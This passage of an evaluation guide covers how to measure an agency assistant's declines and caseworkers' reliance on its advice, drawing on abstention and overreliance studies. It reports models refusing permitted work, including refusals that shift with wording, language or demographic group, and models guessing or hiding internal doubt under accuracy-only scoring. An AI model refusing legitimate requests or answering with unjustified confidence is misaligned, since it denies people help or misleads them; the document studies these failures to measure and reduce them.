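Research papers often report abstention recall and abstention precision instead. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the system declines, here 40 / 50 = 80%. Precision is the share of declined questions that are unanswerable, here 40 / 100 = 40%.

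Reviewers judged all ten answers to unanswerable questions faulty. The other 26 of the 36 known faults were wrong answers to questions that the rulebook does settle, so they would remain even if the assistant recognised every unanswerable question.

As with omissions, the stored passages show whether the search missed the right rule. If the search found the rule and the assistant still declined, the assistant may need different instructions.

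### What an error costs

Suppose the supplier offers a bolder setting and the agency tries it on the same 500 questions.

| | Cautious setting | Bold setting |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 400 | 480 |
| Acceptable answers | 364 | 420 |
| Faulty answers | 36 | 60 |
| Coverage | 80% | 96% |
| Selective accuracy | 91% | 87.5% |
| Acceptable answers out of all questions | 73% | 84% |

The bold setting declines only 20 questions, so it must answer at least 30 of the 50 unanswerable ones. It may still be the better choice, depending on how much harm a faulty answer does. If an acceptable answer is worth 1 point, a decline 0 and a faulty answer −*c*, the cautious setting scores 364 − 36*c* and the bold one 420 − 60*c*. The bold setting adds 56 acceptable answers and 24 faulty ones, so the cautious setting scores higher only if *c* is more than 56 / 24, or about 2.33.

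The agency could estimate *c* from caseworkers' time. If an acceptable answer saves ten minutes and a faulty one takes an hour to fix, *c* is 6. The cautious setting then scores 148 and the bold one 60. If *c* is above 10.1, even the cautious setting scores below zero, and the agency would be better off without the assistant. This could easily be true for appeals, where mistakes do so much harm.

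Declines also waste some time. If the time lost to each one is worth a tenth as much as an acceptable answer, the break-even value of *c* rises from 2.33 to 2.67. The break-even value is also uncertain because it is estimated from a sample. If the bold setting keeps the original 400 answers and adds 80, of which 56 (70%) are acceptable, the interval for that rate is 59% to 79%, so the break-even value could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 3.7. An agency that puts *c* at 6 can choose the cautious setting with some confidence, but one that puts it at 3 needs more data.

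### Why accuracy alone rewards guessing

Ranking the two settings by the share of all questions they answer acceptably sets *c* to zero, so the bold setting scores higher. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most AI benchmarks make the same mistake. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a model can never gain by declining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for declining. They conclude that developers who optimise for these scores end up with models that guess.

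The argument also applies to assistants that search documents, since under this scoring guessing still earns a better score on average than declining when the search finds nothing useful. The argument that this incentive exists is convincing, but the proof doesn't show how much of the guessing in current models the incentive causes.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post on the same research, compares two of the company's models on short factual questions.

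| | GPT-5 Thinking Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

o4-mini answers 2 percentage points more of the questions correctly than GPT-5 Thinking Mini, but it also answers 49 points more of them incorrectly. GPT-5 Thinking Mini therefore scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 4% of the credit for a right one.

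Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and deducting *t* / (1 − *t*) points for each error. The penalty is 1 point at *t* = 0.5 and 9 at *t* = 0.9. (For *t* = 0.75 the paper prints 2, but the formula gives 3.) Answering then raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right exceeds *t*. The same formula gives the agency's break-even value of 2.33 (0.7 / 0.3), because 70% of the bold setting's extra answers were acceptable.

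A *c* of 6 implies a threshold of 6 / 7, or 86%. The agency could put that figure in the assistant's instructions, but it would need to test the result, because a model's estimate of its chance of being right may not be that precise. Running the same questions at thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% would show whether errors fall as the threshold rises.

### The risk-coverage curve

If the assistant gives each answer a confidence score, evaluators can compare every possible confidence threshold for answering. They rank the answers from most to least confident, then lower the threshold one answer at a time. At each step they calculate coverage and selective risk, which is 1 minus selective accuracy. Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve.

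The idea comes from pattern recognition. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, showed that a system that can reject difficult inputs does best by declining when the expected loss from answering is higher than the expected loss from declining. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, defined coverage and risk formally and studied which combinations are achievable. They found that, in the worst case, even a simple type of classifier can guarantee no errors only by declining everything.

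Chow's rule is also optimal only when its probability estimates are accurate. For cases where they are not, *Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposes a separate threshold for each category. The agency could similarly require more confidence for appeals than for routine questions, which would also account for the greater harm from mistakes on appeals.

Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is roughly the average selective risk across all levels of coverage, so lower is better. The table compares the agency's assistant with an invented rival at five of these levels.

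| Coverage | Agency's assistant: faulty answers | Rival: faulty answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 6% |
| 40% | 2% | 6% |
| 60% | 4% | 6% |
| 80% | 9% | 7% |
| 100% | 14% | 12% |
| Average | 6.0% | 7.4% |

The agency's assistant has the better average, but at the 80% coverage the agency plans to use, it would give 36 faulty answers per 500 questions and the rival would give 28. Its better average comes entirely from settings at which it declines at least 40% of questions, and the agency would never choose those. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains that this average, the area under the risk-coverage curve, estimates the expected risk if someone picks the coverage at random.

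Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) point out in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that the area also gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence, because these count at every level of coverage and make up a large share of the answers when coverage is low. They propose dividing the number of wrong answers at each step by the total number of questions, including those the system declined. This makes the two assistants almost equal, at 4.9% and 5.0%. The change substantially altered the rankings of methods on five of the six datasets they tested.

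Traub and colleagues designed their measure for comparing methods in general. For a system with a fixed threshold, they consider selective risk at that threshold appropriate, and the agency should report that figure. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports the area but also gives the risk at 80% and 90% coverage. These risk figures are far more useful for choosing a setting.

An organisation can also start from the highest error rate it will accept. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes how to choose a threshold for declining that lets the system answer as many questions as possible while keeping the error rate on those answers below the limit, with a stated level of confidence. The organisation should then check the threshold on new questions, as *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) does, because a threshold tends to look better on the data used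 to choose it.

### What tests of language models have found

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets. Some questions had no known answer, a false premise, missing details or an answer that had changed since the model's training. Abstention recall ranged from nearly perfect on one dataset to nearly zero on another. Larger models in the Llama family were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones.

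Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models declined 24% less often on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science questions. When the researchers removed essential information from a problem, the models often made it up. Their reasoning sometimes expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models have internal signals that a problem can't be solved, but their answers don't reflect this.

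These models are now old, and newer training methods may have reduced the problem. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, reports a gain from rewarding efficient reasoning. The agency should test its own assistant rather than assume that a newer or larger model will decline appropriately.

Kirichenko and colleagues increased abstention, with little loss of precision, by describing in the instructions when a model should not answer. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) found a worse trade-off on mathematics problems. Warning models that some problems were unsolvable made them all decline more often, but also increased wrongful declines, particularly in French and Greek. After any change to the instructions, the agency should measure both over-refusal and missed abstention.

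Some recent models also decline for reasons unrelated to whether they can answer. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. On one task, the model refused 89% of the time when the gamble was listed first and 1% when the certain outcome was listed first. The agency could ask a few dozen questions, each in several wordings, and count how often the wording changes whether the assistant answers.

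### Coding hedged answers

A reply such as "She probably qualifies, but check her tenancy" could count as answering or as declining to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues count partial answers and responses with caveats as abstention. The Government Digital Service reports that many of the GOV.UK Chat answers it rated inaccurate covered only part of the question. The same partial answer could therefore raise a system's score in one evaluation and lower it in another.

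Small differences in a judge model's instructions can have a similar effect. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) and *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) use nearly identical instructions for detecting abstention, but only the second lists "making assumptions" as a sign of it. A judge following the second paper's instructions would count "Assuming that she rents her home, she qualifies" as an abstention, while one following the first paper's would probably count it as an answer.

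The agency's rubric should include examples of borderline replies, and the agency should validate any judge on this task too. The judge in AbstentionBench matched human labels 88% of the time, although *TIAR* (2026) puts this figure at 82.3%. At either rate, the judge's errors could explain a difference of a few points between two assistants.

A judge model may also refuse to label an exchange. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 returned no usable labels for 5 of 100 exchanges because of the provider's content controls. People had labelled four of those five as refusals. Evaluators should count these cases separately, like any other "cannot assess" verdict, because leaving them out removes some of the refusals under study.

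### How abstention scores mislead

An assistant can raise its selective accuracy by declining hard questions. About a third of the agency assistant's answers about appeals are faulty, compared with 8% of its other answers. If it declined every appeals question, its selective accuracy would rise from 91% to 92%, but caseworkers would get no help on one of the topics where they most need it. Reporting coverage for each topic would reveal this gap.

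*GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models simulate text-based environments, shows how much scores can depend on whether refusals are counted. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 41% of the items and Claude Opus 5 refused 64%, nearly always because of a cybersecurity filter. The two models score almost the same when refusals are excluded, at 44.9% and 44.2%, but about 26% and 16% when each refusal counts as zero. To compare two assistants fairly, the agency should report their coverage and compare their accuracy on the questions that both answered.

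The share of unanswerable questions in a test can also distort results. In the sample that *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* drew from AbstentionBench, 44.7% of the questions were unanswerable, compared with 10% in the agency's log. If the agency's assistant kept the same over-refusal and missed-abstention rates on a test with that higher share, its abstention precision would rise from 40% to 83%. A supplier could truthfully advertise the 83%, but most of the declines caseworkers see would still be unnecessary.

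Expansion can also change this share. If unanswerable questions rose from 10% to 20% of the total and the assistant's error rates stayed the same, the fault rate among its answers would rise from 9% to about 12%.

### Unequal refusal

An average over-refusal rate can hide large differences between groups. *VISTA* (2026) tested six models that answer questions about pictures of people. One, Phi-3.5-Vision, refused 65% of the time for pictures of people in the Asian group and 49% for those in the Middle Eastern group. Four of the six models rarely refused for any group, so the problem is limited to particular models, and testing can detect it.

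Refusal rates also vary with language and context. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked models about Swiss popular votes. Given only brief information, Gemini refused 98% of the questions in German and 54% in Romansh, but with full context it refused 13%. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), adding a supreme-court context to prompts about violence raised refusals by the small model Llama 3.1 8B from 15% to 40% in French and from 13% to 54% in German. Another small model, Qwen 3, hardly refused. An agency that runs a small model on its own computers should check whether describing the agency's official role in the instructions increases refusals.

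Refusals are much rarer in some settings. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on open-ended medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o had the highest refusal rate, at 0.44% overall and 2% in Zulu, while the newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%. The study counted only explicit refusals with no useful information, so it would have missed vague or partial answers.

To compare languages, evaluators should ask the same questions in each one. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) did this with 100 prompts in English and Somali, and used an exact McNemar test, which counts only the prompts that a model refused in one language but not the other. Suppose the agency asks 100 answerable questions in two languages, and the assistant declines 8 in both, 2 only in the first and 14 only in the second. If language made no difference, the 16 mismatches would split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 would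 occur only 0.4% of the time. The agency should fix the extra refusals in the second language before expanding to offices that use it.

### Where declined questions go

A caseworker still needs an answer after the assistant declines. She may look it up or ask a colleague, but she may instead paste the question and the client's details into a public chatbot. The pilot's log would record a safe decline, even though she may be relying on a chatbot that has no access to the rulebook and that the agency can't monitor.

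At the pilot's coverage, a system that answered 100,000 questions a year would decline another 25,000. If caseworkers took one in ten of the declined questions to a public chatbot, 2,500 questions a year would leave the agency's control. That would be a serious privacy problem and would undo some of the benefit of the cautious setting.

The agency could take a random sample of declines and ask the caseworkers what they did next. The replies should be anonymous, because few people would otherwise admit to breaking a rule. The agency should also give caseworkers another way to get an answer when the assistant declines, such as a link to the relevant chapter or a specialist who can reply the same day. The Government Digital Service is working on a similar handover from GOV.UK Chat to departments' support staff. The specialists' replies would show which questions the assistant should have been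 able to answer.

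## Testing for overreliance in a controlled study

About 9% of the answers from the agency's assistant are faulty, and the harm they do depends on how caseworkers use them. Everyday use provides some hints, but it rarely shows what a caseworker would have decided alone. In a controlled study, evaluators choose the cases, know the right decisions and deliberately put known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the advice.

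### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Trust is an attitude, such as believing that the assistant is usually right, while reliance is an act, such as telling a client what the assistant said. Appropriate reliance means following the assistant's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance.

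People can rely on a system they do not trust. A caseworker with a full waiting room, for example, may use an answer she doubts. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, note that time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect reliance, so trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

People who trust an AI system more can also get better results even if they judge its accuracy poorly. In the food-assistance experiment by Gosciak and colleagues, caseworkers who thought the chatbot was more accurate scored higher, although their ratings had almost no relation to its true accuracy. They probably scored higher because they followed it more often. Even the worst chatbot in the study was about as accurate as caseworkers working alone, so following any of them tended to help.

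### The two-step test

The usual test has three stages, two of which are decisions.

1. The caseworker reads a case and records a decision without the assistant.
2. She sees the assistant's advice.
3. She decides again, keeping her first decision or changing it.

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used this kind of design. The first decision is essential because it shows whether the advice changed someone's mind or matched what they already thought.

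In a hypothetical study, the agency gives 30 caseworkers 20 closed cases each. For each case, the caseworker answers yes or no to whether the client is entitled to a benefit. The AI system's advice is wrong in 5 of each caseworker's 20 cases.

| | Advice wrong | Advice right | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 150 | 450 | 600 |
| Right at first | 100 | 270 | 370 |
| Right at first and still right at the end | 70 | 265 | 335 |
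| Wrong at first but right at the end | 5 | 126 | 131 |
| Right at the end | 75 | 391 | 466 |
| Accuracy before advice | 67% | 60% | 62% |
| Accuracy after advice | 50% | 87% | 78% |

The assistant makes caseworkers more accurate overall, by 16 percentage points, but less accurate by 17 points where its advice is wrong. A manager who saw only the last column would miss that loss. Four figures describe what happened.

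- **Overreliance** is the share of decisions with wrong advice that end wrong: 75 / 150 = 50%.
- **Underreliance** is the share of decisions with right advice that end wrong: 59 / 450 = 13%.
- **Relative AI reliance** covers decisions that started wrong and received right advice. It is the share that switched to the right answer: 126 / 180 = 0.70.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers decisions that started right and received wrong advice. It is the share that stayed right: 70 / 100 = 0.70.

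The two relative measures should be read together. Suppose a caseworker followed the advice in 70% of disagreements without considering whether it was right. Her relative AI reliance would be 0.70 and her relative self-reliance 0.30. The two would add up to 1 whatever share she followed, while perfect judgement would give 2. The agency's measures add up to 1.4, so its caseworkers can tell good advice from bad to some extent.

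### Reweighting to the pilot's error rate

The advice was wrong in 25% of the study's cases, compared with 9% in the pilot. To estimate accuracy at the pilot's rate, the agency combines the results for wrong and right advice in those proportions:

0.09 × 50% + 0.91 × 86.9% = 84%

The same calculation for the first decisions gives 61%, so the assistant still helps a lot. But if caseworkers copied every answer from the system, they would be right 91% of the time, which is 7 points better than they do by judging the answers themselves.

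In the study, caseworkers were right 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the system's advice. These results imply that caseworkers do better than the system only when its advice is wrong more than about 21% of the time. A study with many seeded errors can therefore suggest that human review improves accuracy when, at the system's real error rate, it makes decisions less accurate.

Copying all the advice would reduce caseworkers' total errors but could still do more harm. In 1,000 decisions at the pilot's rate, they would make about 45 errors when the advice is wrong and 119 when it is right. Copying would remove the 119 but add 45 that they now catch. If the errors they catch are on average more than 2.6 times as harmful as the ones they introduce, using their own judgement does less harm than copying. Most of their errors come from rejecting good advice, which an agency would miss if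 it worried only about overreliance.

Schoeffer and colleagues warn against judging a change to a system by accuracy alone, for a related reason. If a training course persuaded caseworkers to accept everything the assistant produced, accuracy would rise from 84% to 91%, but overreliance would rise from 50% to 100% and nobody would be checking the assistant.

### Three views of the same decisions

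Researchers disagree about which decisions count as overreliance. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of the 22 experiments used the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. The table applies their labels to the agency's 600 decisions.

| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Number | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 45 | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
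| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 5 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial underreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 54 | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 126 | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 30 | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 70 | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
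| Right | Right | Wrong | 5 | Underreliance | Not counted | Detrimental underreliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 265 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

The traditional view is based only on the advice and the final decision. By that measure there are 75 cases of overreliance, but in 45 of them the caseworker was wrong before she saw the advice. The figure therefore depends partly on how much caseworkers already know. Suppose they had initially been right in only 50 of the 150 decisions with wrong advice, and had responded to the advice as before. Overreliance would be 70% instead of 50%, although relative self-reliance would still be 0.70.

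The appropriateness view, which dates from 2023, counts only the 280 decisions in which the caseworker and the advice initially disagreed. This is the better measure of whether people can tell good advice from bad. It leaves out the 45 cases in which wrong advice confirmed a caseworker's mistake, though those clients also got a wrong decision. An unsure caseworker might have looked up the rule if the assistant had not agreed with her.

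Under the dominance view, reliance depends on whether the advice changed the decision, and whether the change was for better or worse. Caseworkers changed 166 decisions, 131 to the right answer and 35 to the wrong one. The labels are confusing, since a caseworker who corrects her mistake after good advice has shown "beneficial overreliance". The agency should still publish all eight counts, because a reader can calculate any of these measures from them, and should report overreliance and relative self-reliance side by side.

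### Switch fraction and weight of advice

The switch fraction, one of two older measures of how far advice moves people, is the share of initial disagreements in which the user changes to the system's answer. For the agency it is (30 + 126) / 280 = 56%. Another team could get the same 56% by accepting all 100 pieces of wrong advice and only 56 of the 180 pieces of right advice, so the switch fraction doesn't measure how well users judge the advice.

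Weight of advice is for numerical answers:

(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a caseworker calculates a weekly payment of 80, the assistant suggests 100, and she settles on 95. She moved 15 of the 20 units toward the assistant's figure, so the weight is 15 / 20 = 0.75. *Under what influence*, by Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, gives the formula with absolute values, which cannot show direction. If the caseworker had moved from 80 to 65, away from the advice, that version would also give 0.75, whereas the signed version would give −0.75.

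Weight of advice is undefined when the first answer equals the advice. It also gives the same score for moving toward a wrong figure as for moving toward a right one, so the agency would need to average it separately for right and wrong advice.

### Too little reliance or poor judgement?

If half of all wrong advice leads to a wrong decision, telling caseworkers to trust the assistant less might help. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to check. It compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees both the person's first answer and the system's, and chooses between them.

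For the agency, the calculation has four steps.

1. **Baseline.** The ideal decision-maker must pick one source for every case. Copying the advice gives 450 right decisions and keeping one's own answer gives 370, so the baseline is 450.
2. **Benchmark.** She may now choose case by case. If she always chose correctly, she would be right whenever either source was right, which is 550 times.
3. **Same reliance, perfect choice.** Caseworkers followed the advice in 156 of the 280 disagreements. If they had followed it in the best 156, all from the 180 where it was right, they would have made 526 right decisions.
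4. **Actual performance.** They made 466.

The benchmark is 100 decisions above the baseline, and caseworkers gained only 16 of those. They lost 24 by following the advice too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and the other 60 by following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss.

The ideal decision-maker follows the assistant's advice in 64% of disagreements, while the caseworkers follow it in 56%. By this definition the caseworkers underrely on the assistant, even though the usual measure puts their overreliance at 50%. Both results hold because they follow advice slightly too rarely and often follow it in the wrong cases. Telling them to trust the assistant less would probably make the underreliance worse. Helping them recognise the kinds of answer that tend to be wrong would be more useful.

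Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed an experiment on law-school admission questions. When explanations didn't improve results, the original researchers blamed overreliance. People did follow the system too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

A second reanalysis looked at an experiment on fake hotel reviews. The system was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by adding their answers to the system's. No interface could have made people and the system together much better than the system alone, so the experiment was a poor test of whether an interface could do so. The agency should calculate the baseline and benchmark on a small trial before it pays for a full study.

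The benchmark of 550 is an upper limit, because nobody could always know which source was right. Guo and colleagues also describe a more cautious version, calculated by grouping similar cases, finding the better source for each group and checking the result on data held back from that analysis. With only 600 decisions, the agency could form at most a few broad groups.

Campagner and colleagues object that this approach gives credit for accepting right advice but not for rejecting wrong advice. That criticism is fair for the reliance level taken alone, but it does not apply to discrimination loss, which grows each time someone follows wrong advice that they could have rejected.

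### What clinicians did with advice

Campagner and colleagues applied many measures to four studies of medical diagnosis. They report 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions, but the four samples they describe add up to 314 people. In every study, the clinicians made a decision, saw the advice and then decided again.

Two of the measures are odds ratios. The automation bias ratio compares how often clinicians gave up a right answer after wrong advice with how often they kept their answer. The self-anchoring ratio compares how often they kept a wrong answer despite right advice with how often they corrected it. A value of 1 means the two outcomes were equally common.

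| Study | Clinicians | Accuracy of advice | Final agreement with advice | Decisions changed | Automation bias | Self-anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 12 | 80% | 71% | 6% | 0.02 | 6.94 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 21 | 70% | 79% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Spinal X-rays | 7 | 78% | 72% | 24% | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Endoscopy | 274 | 80% | 81% | 8% | 0.21 | 1.90 |

Clinicians agreed with the advice most of the time but seldom changed their minds, so much of the agreement existed before they saw the advice. This pattern was strongest among the radiologists reading knee scans. When they were wrong and the advice was right, they kept their answer about seven times as often as they corrected it. They almost never gave up a right answer.

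The paper's threshold for automation bias is too lenient. It treats figures below 1 as no significant sign of the bias, and all of its figures are below 1. The agency's caseworkers would score only 0.40, even though they gave up 30 of 100 right answers. The 0.30 for heart traces means clinicians gave up roughly a quarter of the right answers that wrong advice contradicted, and the paper elsewhere describes this figure as particularly high.

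Less experienced clinicians responded differently. When novices reading heart traces saw advice without an explanation, they changed about a quarter of their decisions, always to match the advice. They benefited most from it, but because they followed it so readily, their decisions would also suffer most if it got worse. An agency whose pilot users were experienced volunteers should therefore recruit newer staff for its study, since many of the 2,000 caseworkers will be similarly inexperienced.

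Small samples limit some of these comparisons. The X-ray study had 7 orthopaedists and 12 images, or 84 decisions, yet the paper highlights it as the setting where advice had the most influence. The pooled results mostly reflect endoscopy.

In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026) report that advice raised accuracy by 2 points across six diagnostic settings and that ignoring good advice was a bigger problem than accepting bad advice. Two of the three researchers also worked on *Under what influence*, and the two studies share some settings, so this is probably not independent confirmation.

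Campagner and colleagues also report that appropriate reliance was well below 50%. This is less alarming than it sounds because their measure depends on changes in confidence. A clinician who is right, receives correct advice and keeps her answer counts as a success only if her confidence rises, while one who is wrong, receives wrong advice and keeps her answer counts as a success if her confidence falls. On the agency's 600 decisions, the measure would be 34% if nobody's confidence changed and 85% if everyone's changed in the direction the measure rewards, so the agency should not use it as a target.

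### What caseworkers did with a chatbot

Gosciak and colleagues found a much larger effect of wrong advice. They looked separately at the 35 questions that some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion. Caseworkers without a chatbot got 38% of these right. Wrong suggestions roughly halved that figure, to about 19%, while right ones raised it to 73%.

The same caseworkers also rejected good advice. On the hardest questions they scored 22% alone and 65% with a chatbot that was always right, so they still turned down about a third of its suggestions. One group can show a lot of both overreliance and underreliance if its members cannot tell which advice is good.

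Several differences could explain why wrong advice did more damage among the caseworkers than among the clinicians. The clinicians were mostly working in their own specialty. The caseworkers faced questions chosen to be difficult, only 4% described the material as very familiar, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up. They also saw the suggestion before answering.

The study should match the agency's working conditions where possible. Caseworkers should have the rulebook, working citations and about as much time as they have with a client. If they cannot open the cited rule, the study measures how well they guess. In the food-assistance experiment, the median time per question was 37 seconds with suggestions and 38 without, which left little time to check them.

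The study should also use real caseworkers. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay participants, often on tasks outside their experience. Those experiments are useful for comparing designs, but their overreliance rates are a poor guide to how trained staff would behave.

### Deciding first changes behaviour

Someone who has just written down a decision is less likely to accept the advice, because she has thought about the case and may want to defend her answer. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people can anchor on their first guess, and that many real decisions do not include an unaided first attempt. A caseworker with an assistant usually consults it before she has made up her mind.

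The two-step test probably understates overreliance in normal use, because making people think before they see advice resembles cognitive forcing, a family of designs that slow users down and make them engage with a problem. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the few interventions that improved appropriate reliance. Deciding first may also partly explain why the clinicians were reluctant to change their minds. It is unlikely to be the only cause, because the caseworkers who saw suggestions immediately also rejected good ones.

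The direct evidence is mixed. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some made a prediction before seeing the system's recommendation, and others saw the recommendation immediately. The original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups, but Guo and colleagues question that conclusion because the best achievable score differed between them.

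In a one-step test, people see the case and the advice together and decide once. Evaluators compare them with a control group that gets no advice, as Gosciak and colleagues did. This format is closer to normal work, but evaluators can't tell which individuals changed their minds, because a caseworker who gives a wrong answer after wrong advice may have been wrong anyway.

The agency could run both tests by randomly assigning 30 caseworkers to each and using the two-step group's first decisions as the control for the one-step group. Suppose the one-step group made the wrong final decision in 95 of 150 cases with wrong advice (63%), compared with 50% in the two-step group. That would suggest that deciding first helps caseworkers resist wrong advice, and the agency might build that step into the assistant for appeals. But with groups this small, the 95% interval for the difference would run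 from about −2 to 28 points, so the agency would need more caseworkers to be sure.

### Choosing the seeded errors

Seeded errors can be too easy to notice. If evaluators change a savings limit from 6,000 to 60,000, most caseworkers will catch it, and the study will measure less overreliance than the pilot's real faults would cause. The 36 faulty answers from the pilot are a better source of errors. The 16 that were fully grounded are probably the hardest to catch, and they should make up about the same share of the errors in the study as they did in the pilot. Separate results for each type of fault would show which ones caseworkers miss.

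Wrong advice should appear on different cases for different caseworkers. If all 30 caseworkers saw it on the same five cases, the result would depend heavily on those five. The agency can divide its 20 cases into four sets of five and prepare four versions of the test, each with wrong advice on a different set. Every case then appears with wrong advice for seven or eight caseworkers and with right advice for the rest. In the invented results, first decisions were right 67% of the time on cases where the advice that followed was wrong, and 60% of the time on the others. With this rotation, a gap of that size would be due to chance.

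The agency seeds errors in 25% of cases because, at the pilot's 9% rate, the whole study would contain only 54 decisions with wrong advice. But errors can also be too frequent, since a caseworker who has spotted three mistakes may start to check everything. Schoeffer and colleagues cite research in which people relied too much on a highly accurate system and too little on a poor one. However, Gosciak and colleagues found that how often caseworkers followed suggestions did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots or change significantly during the test.

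If people do become less careful when errors are rare, the reweighted figure of 84% is wrong. Suppose 9% of the advice was wrong, and caseworkers made the wrong decision in 70% of those cases but the right decision in 95% of the cases where the advice was right. Their accuracy would be 89% rather than 84%, but wrong decisions made after wrong advice would rise from 45 to 63 in every 1,000 decisions.

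The agency can look for this by comparing the first five cases with the last five. It could also give some caseworkers a version with only one or two errors. Either way, it should tell everyone in advance, as it would in a real rollout, that the advice may contain mistakes, but not how many.

### Decisions cluster by person

Some caseworkers check everything and others accept everything, so five decisions from one person carry less information than one decision each from five people. The usual adjustment divides the number of decisions by a design effect:

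1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of decisions per person and ρ is the correlation between decisions by the same person. With *m* = 5 and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1.8, so the agency's 150 decisions with wrong advice provide about as much information as 83 independent ones. The 95% interval for its overreliance rate widens from 42–58% to about 39–61%.

A correlation of 0.2 between one person's results on different tasks is realistic. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), 61 community health workers in India each completed four tasks on trust. The researchers estimated that the 244 tasks were worth 140 to 190 independent observations, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.1 to 0.25.

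Adding people therefore helps more than adding cases. Doubling the number of caseworkers to 60 would give the agency the equivalent of 167 independent decisions with wrong advice. Keeping 30 caseworkers and doubling the number of cases would give it only 107, and the longer test would tire people more.

To calculate intervals for the other measures, evaluators can resample caseworkers, keeping each one's 20 decisions together, just as they resample whole answers when claims share a cause of error. A published interval that looks too narrow may mean that researchers skipped this step or made another mistake. In the knee-scan study, Campagner and colleagues report specialists' agreement with explained advice as 70%, with an interval of 69% to 71%. An interval that narrow would require about 8,000 independent decisions, but all 12 radiologists together made only 720 with explained advice.

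### When an answer is partly right

The two-step test works for yes-or-no cases, but the assistant writes sentences. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, which complicates older ways of measuring overreliance. Suppose the assistant writes, "She qualifies for the funeral grant, which covers burial fees, and she must claim within three months," and only the deadline is wrong. A caseworker who corrects the deadline and uses the rest has neither accepted nor rejected the whole answer.

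For open-ended questions, the agency could ask caseworkers to write what they would tell the client. Reviewers who have not seen the assistant's answer would then mark whether the seeded mistake appears in each reply. Suppose caseworkers write 150 replies, and they repeat the mistake in 60, correct it in 30 and leave the point out in 60. Overreliance on that claim would be 60 out of 150, or 40%.

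The 60 omissions are harder to interpret because some caseworkers may have doubted the deadline and others may have just been brief. The evaluators can compare these replies with replies to the same question when the deadline was right. If caseworkers leave out the right deadline just as often, the omissions aren't evidence that anyone noticed the mistake.

Explanations need their own test, because they can be wrong even when the advice is right. In the heart-trace study, a cardiologist wrote the explanations and deliberately made 40% of them incorrect or not fully relevant. The agency could attach a wrong rule number to some correct answers and count how many caseworkers abandon the answer, find the correct rule or never open the citation.

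Some questions, such as whether a broken boiler counts as "exceptional hardship", have no agreed answer. Evaluators can't score these for overreliance, but they can measure how much the assistant's advice changes caseworkers' decisions. Half the caseworkers see advice to pay the allowance and half see advice to refuse it. If 70% of the first group would pay and only 40% of the second, the outcome for about three clients in ten would depend on the assistant's advice.

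## Reading overreliance signals in pilot logs

The controlled study tests 30 caseworkers on 20 closed cases. The pilot's log covers every question that 40 caseworkers asked during real work, so it is better evidence of their habits. But several measures of reliance require the right answer or the caseworker's own answer before she saw the assistant's, and the log seldom contains either.

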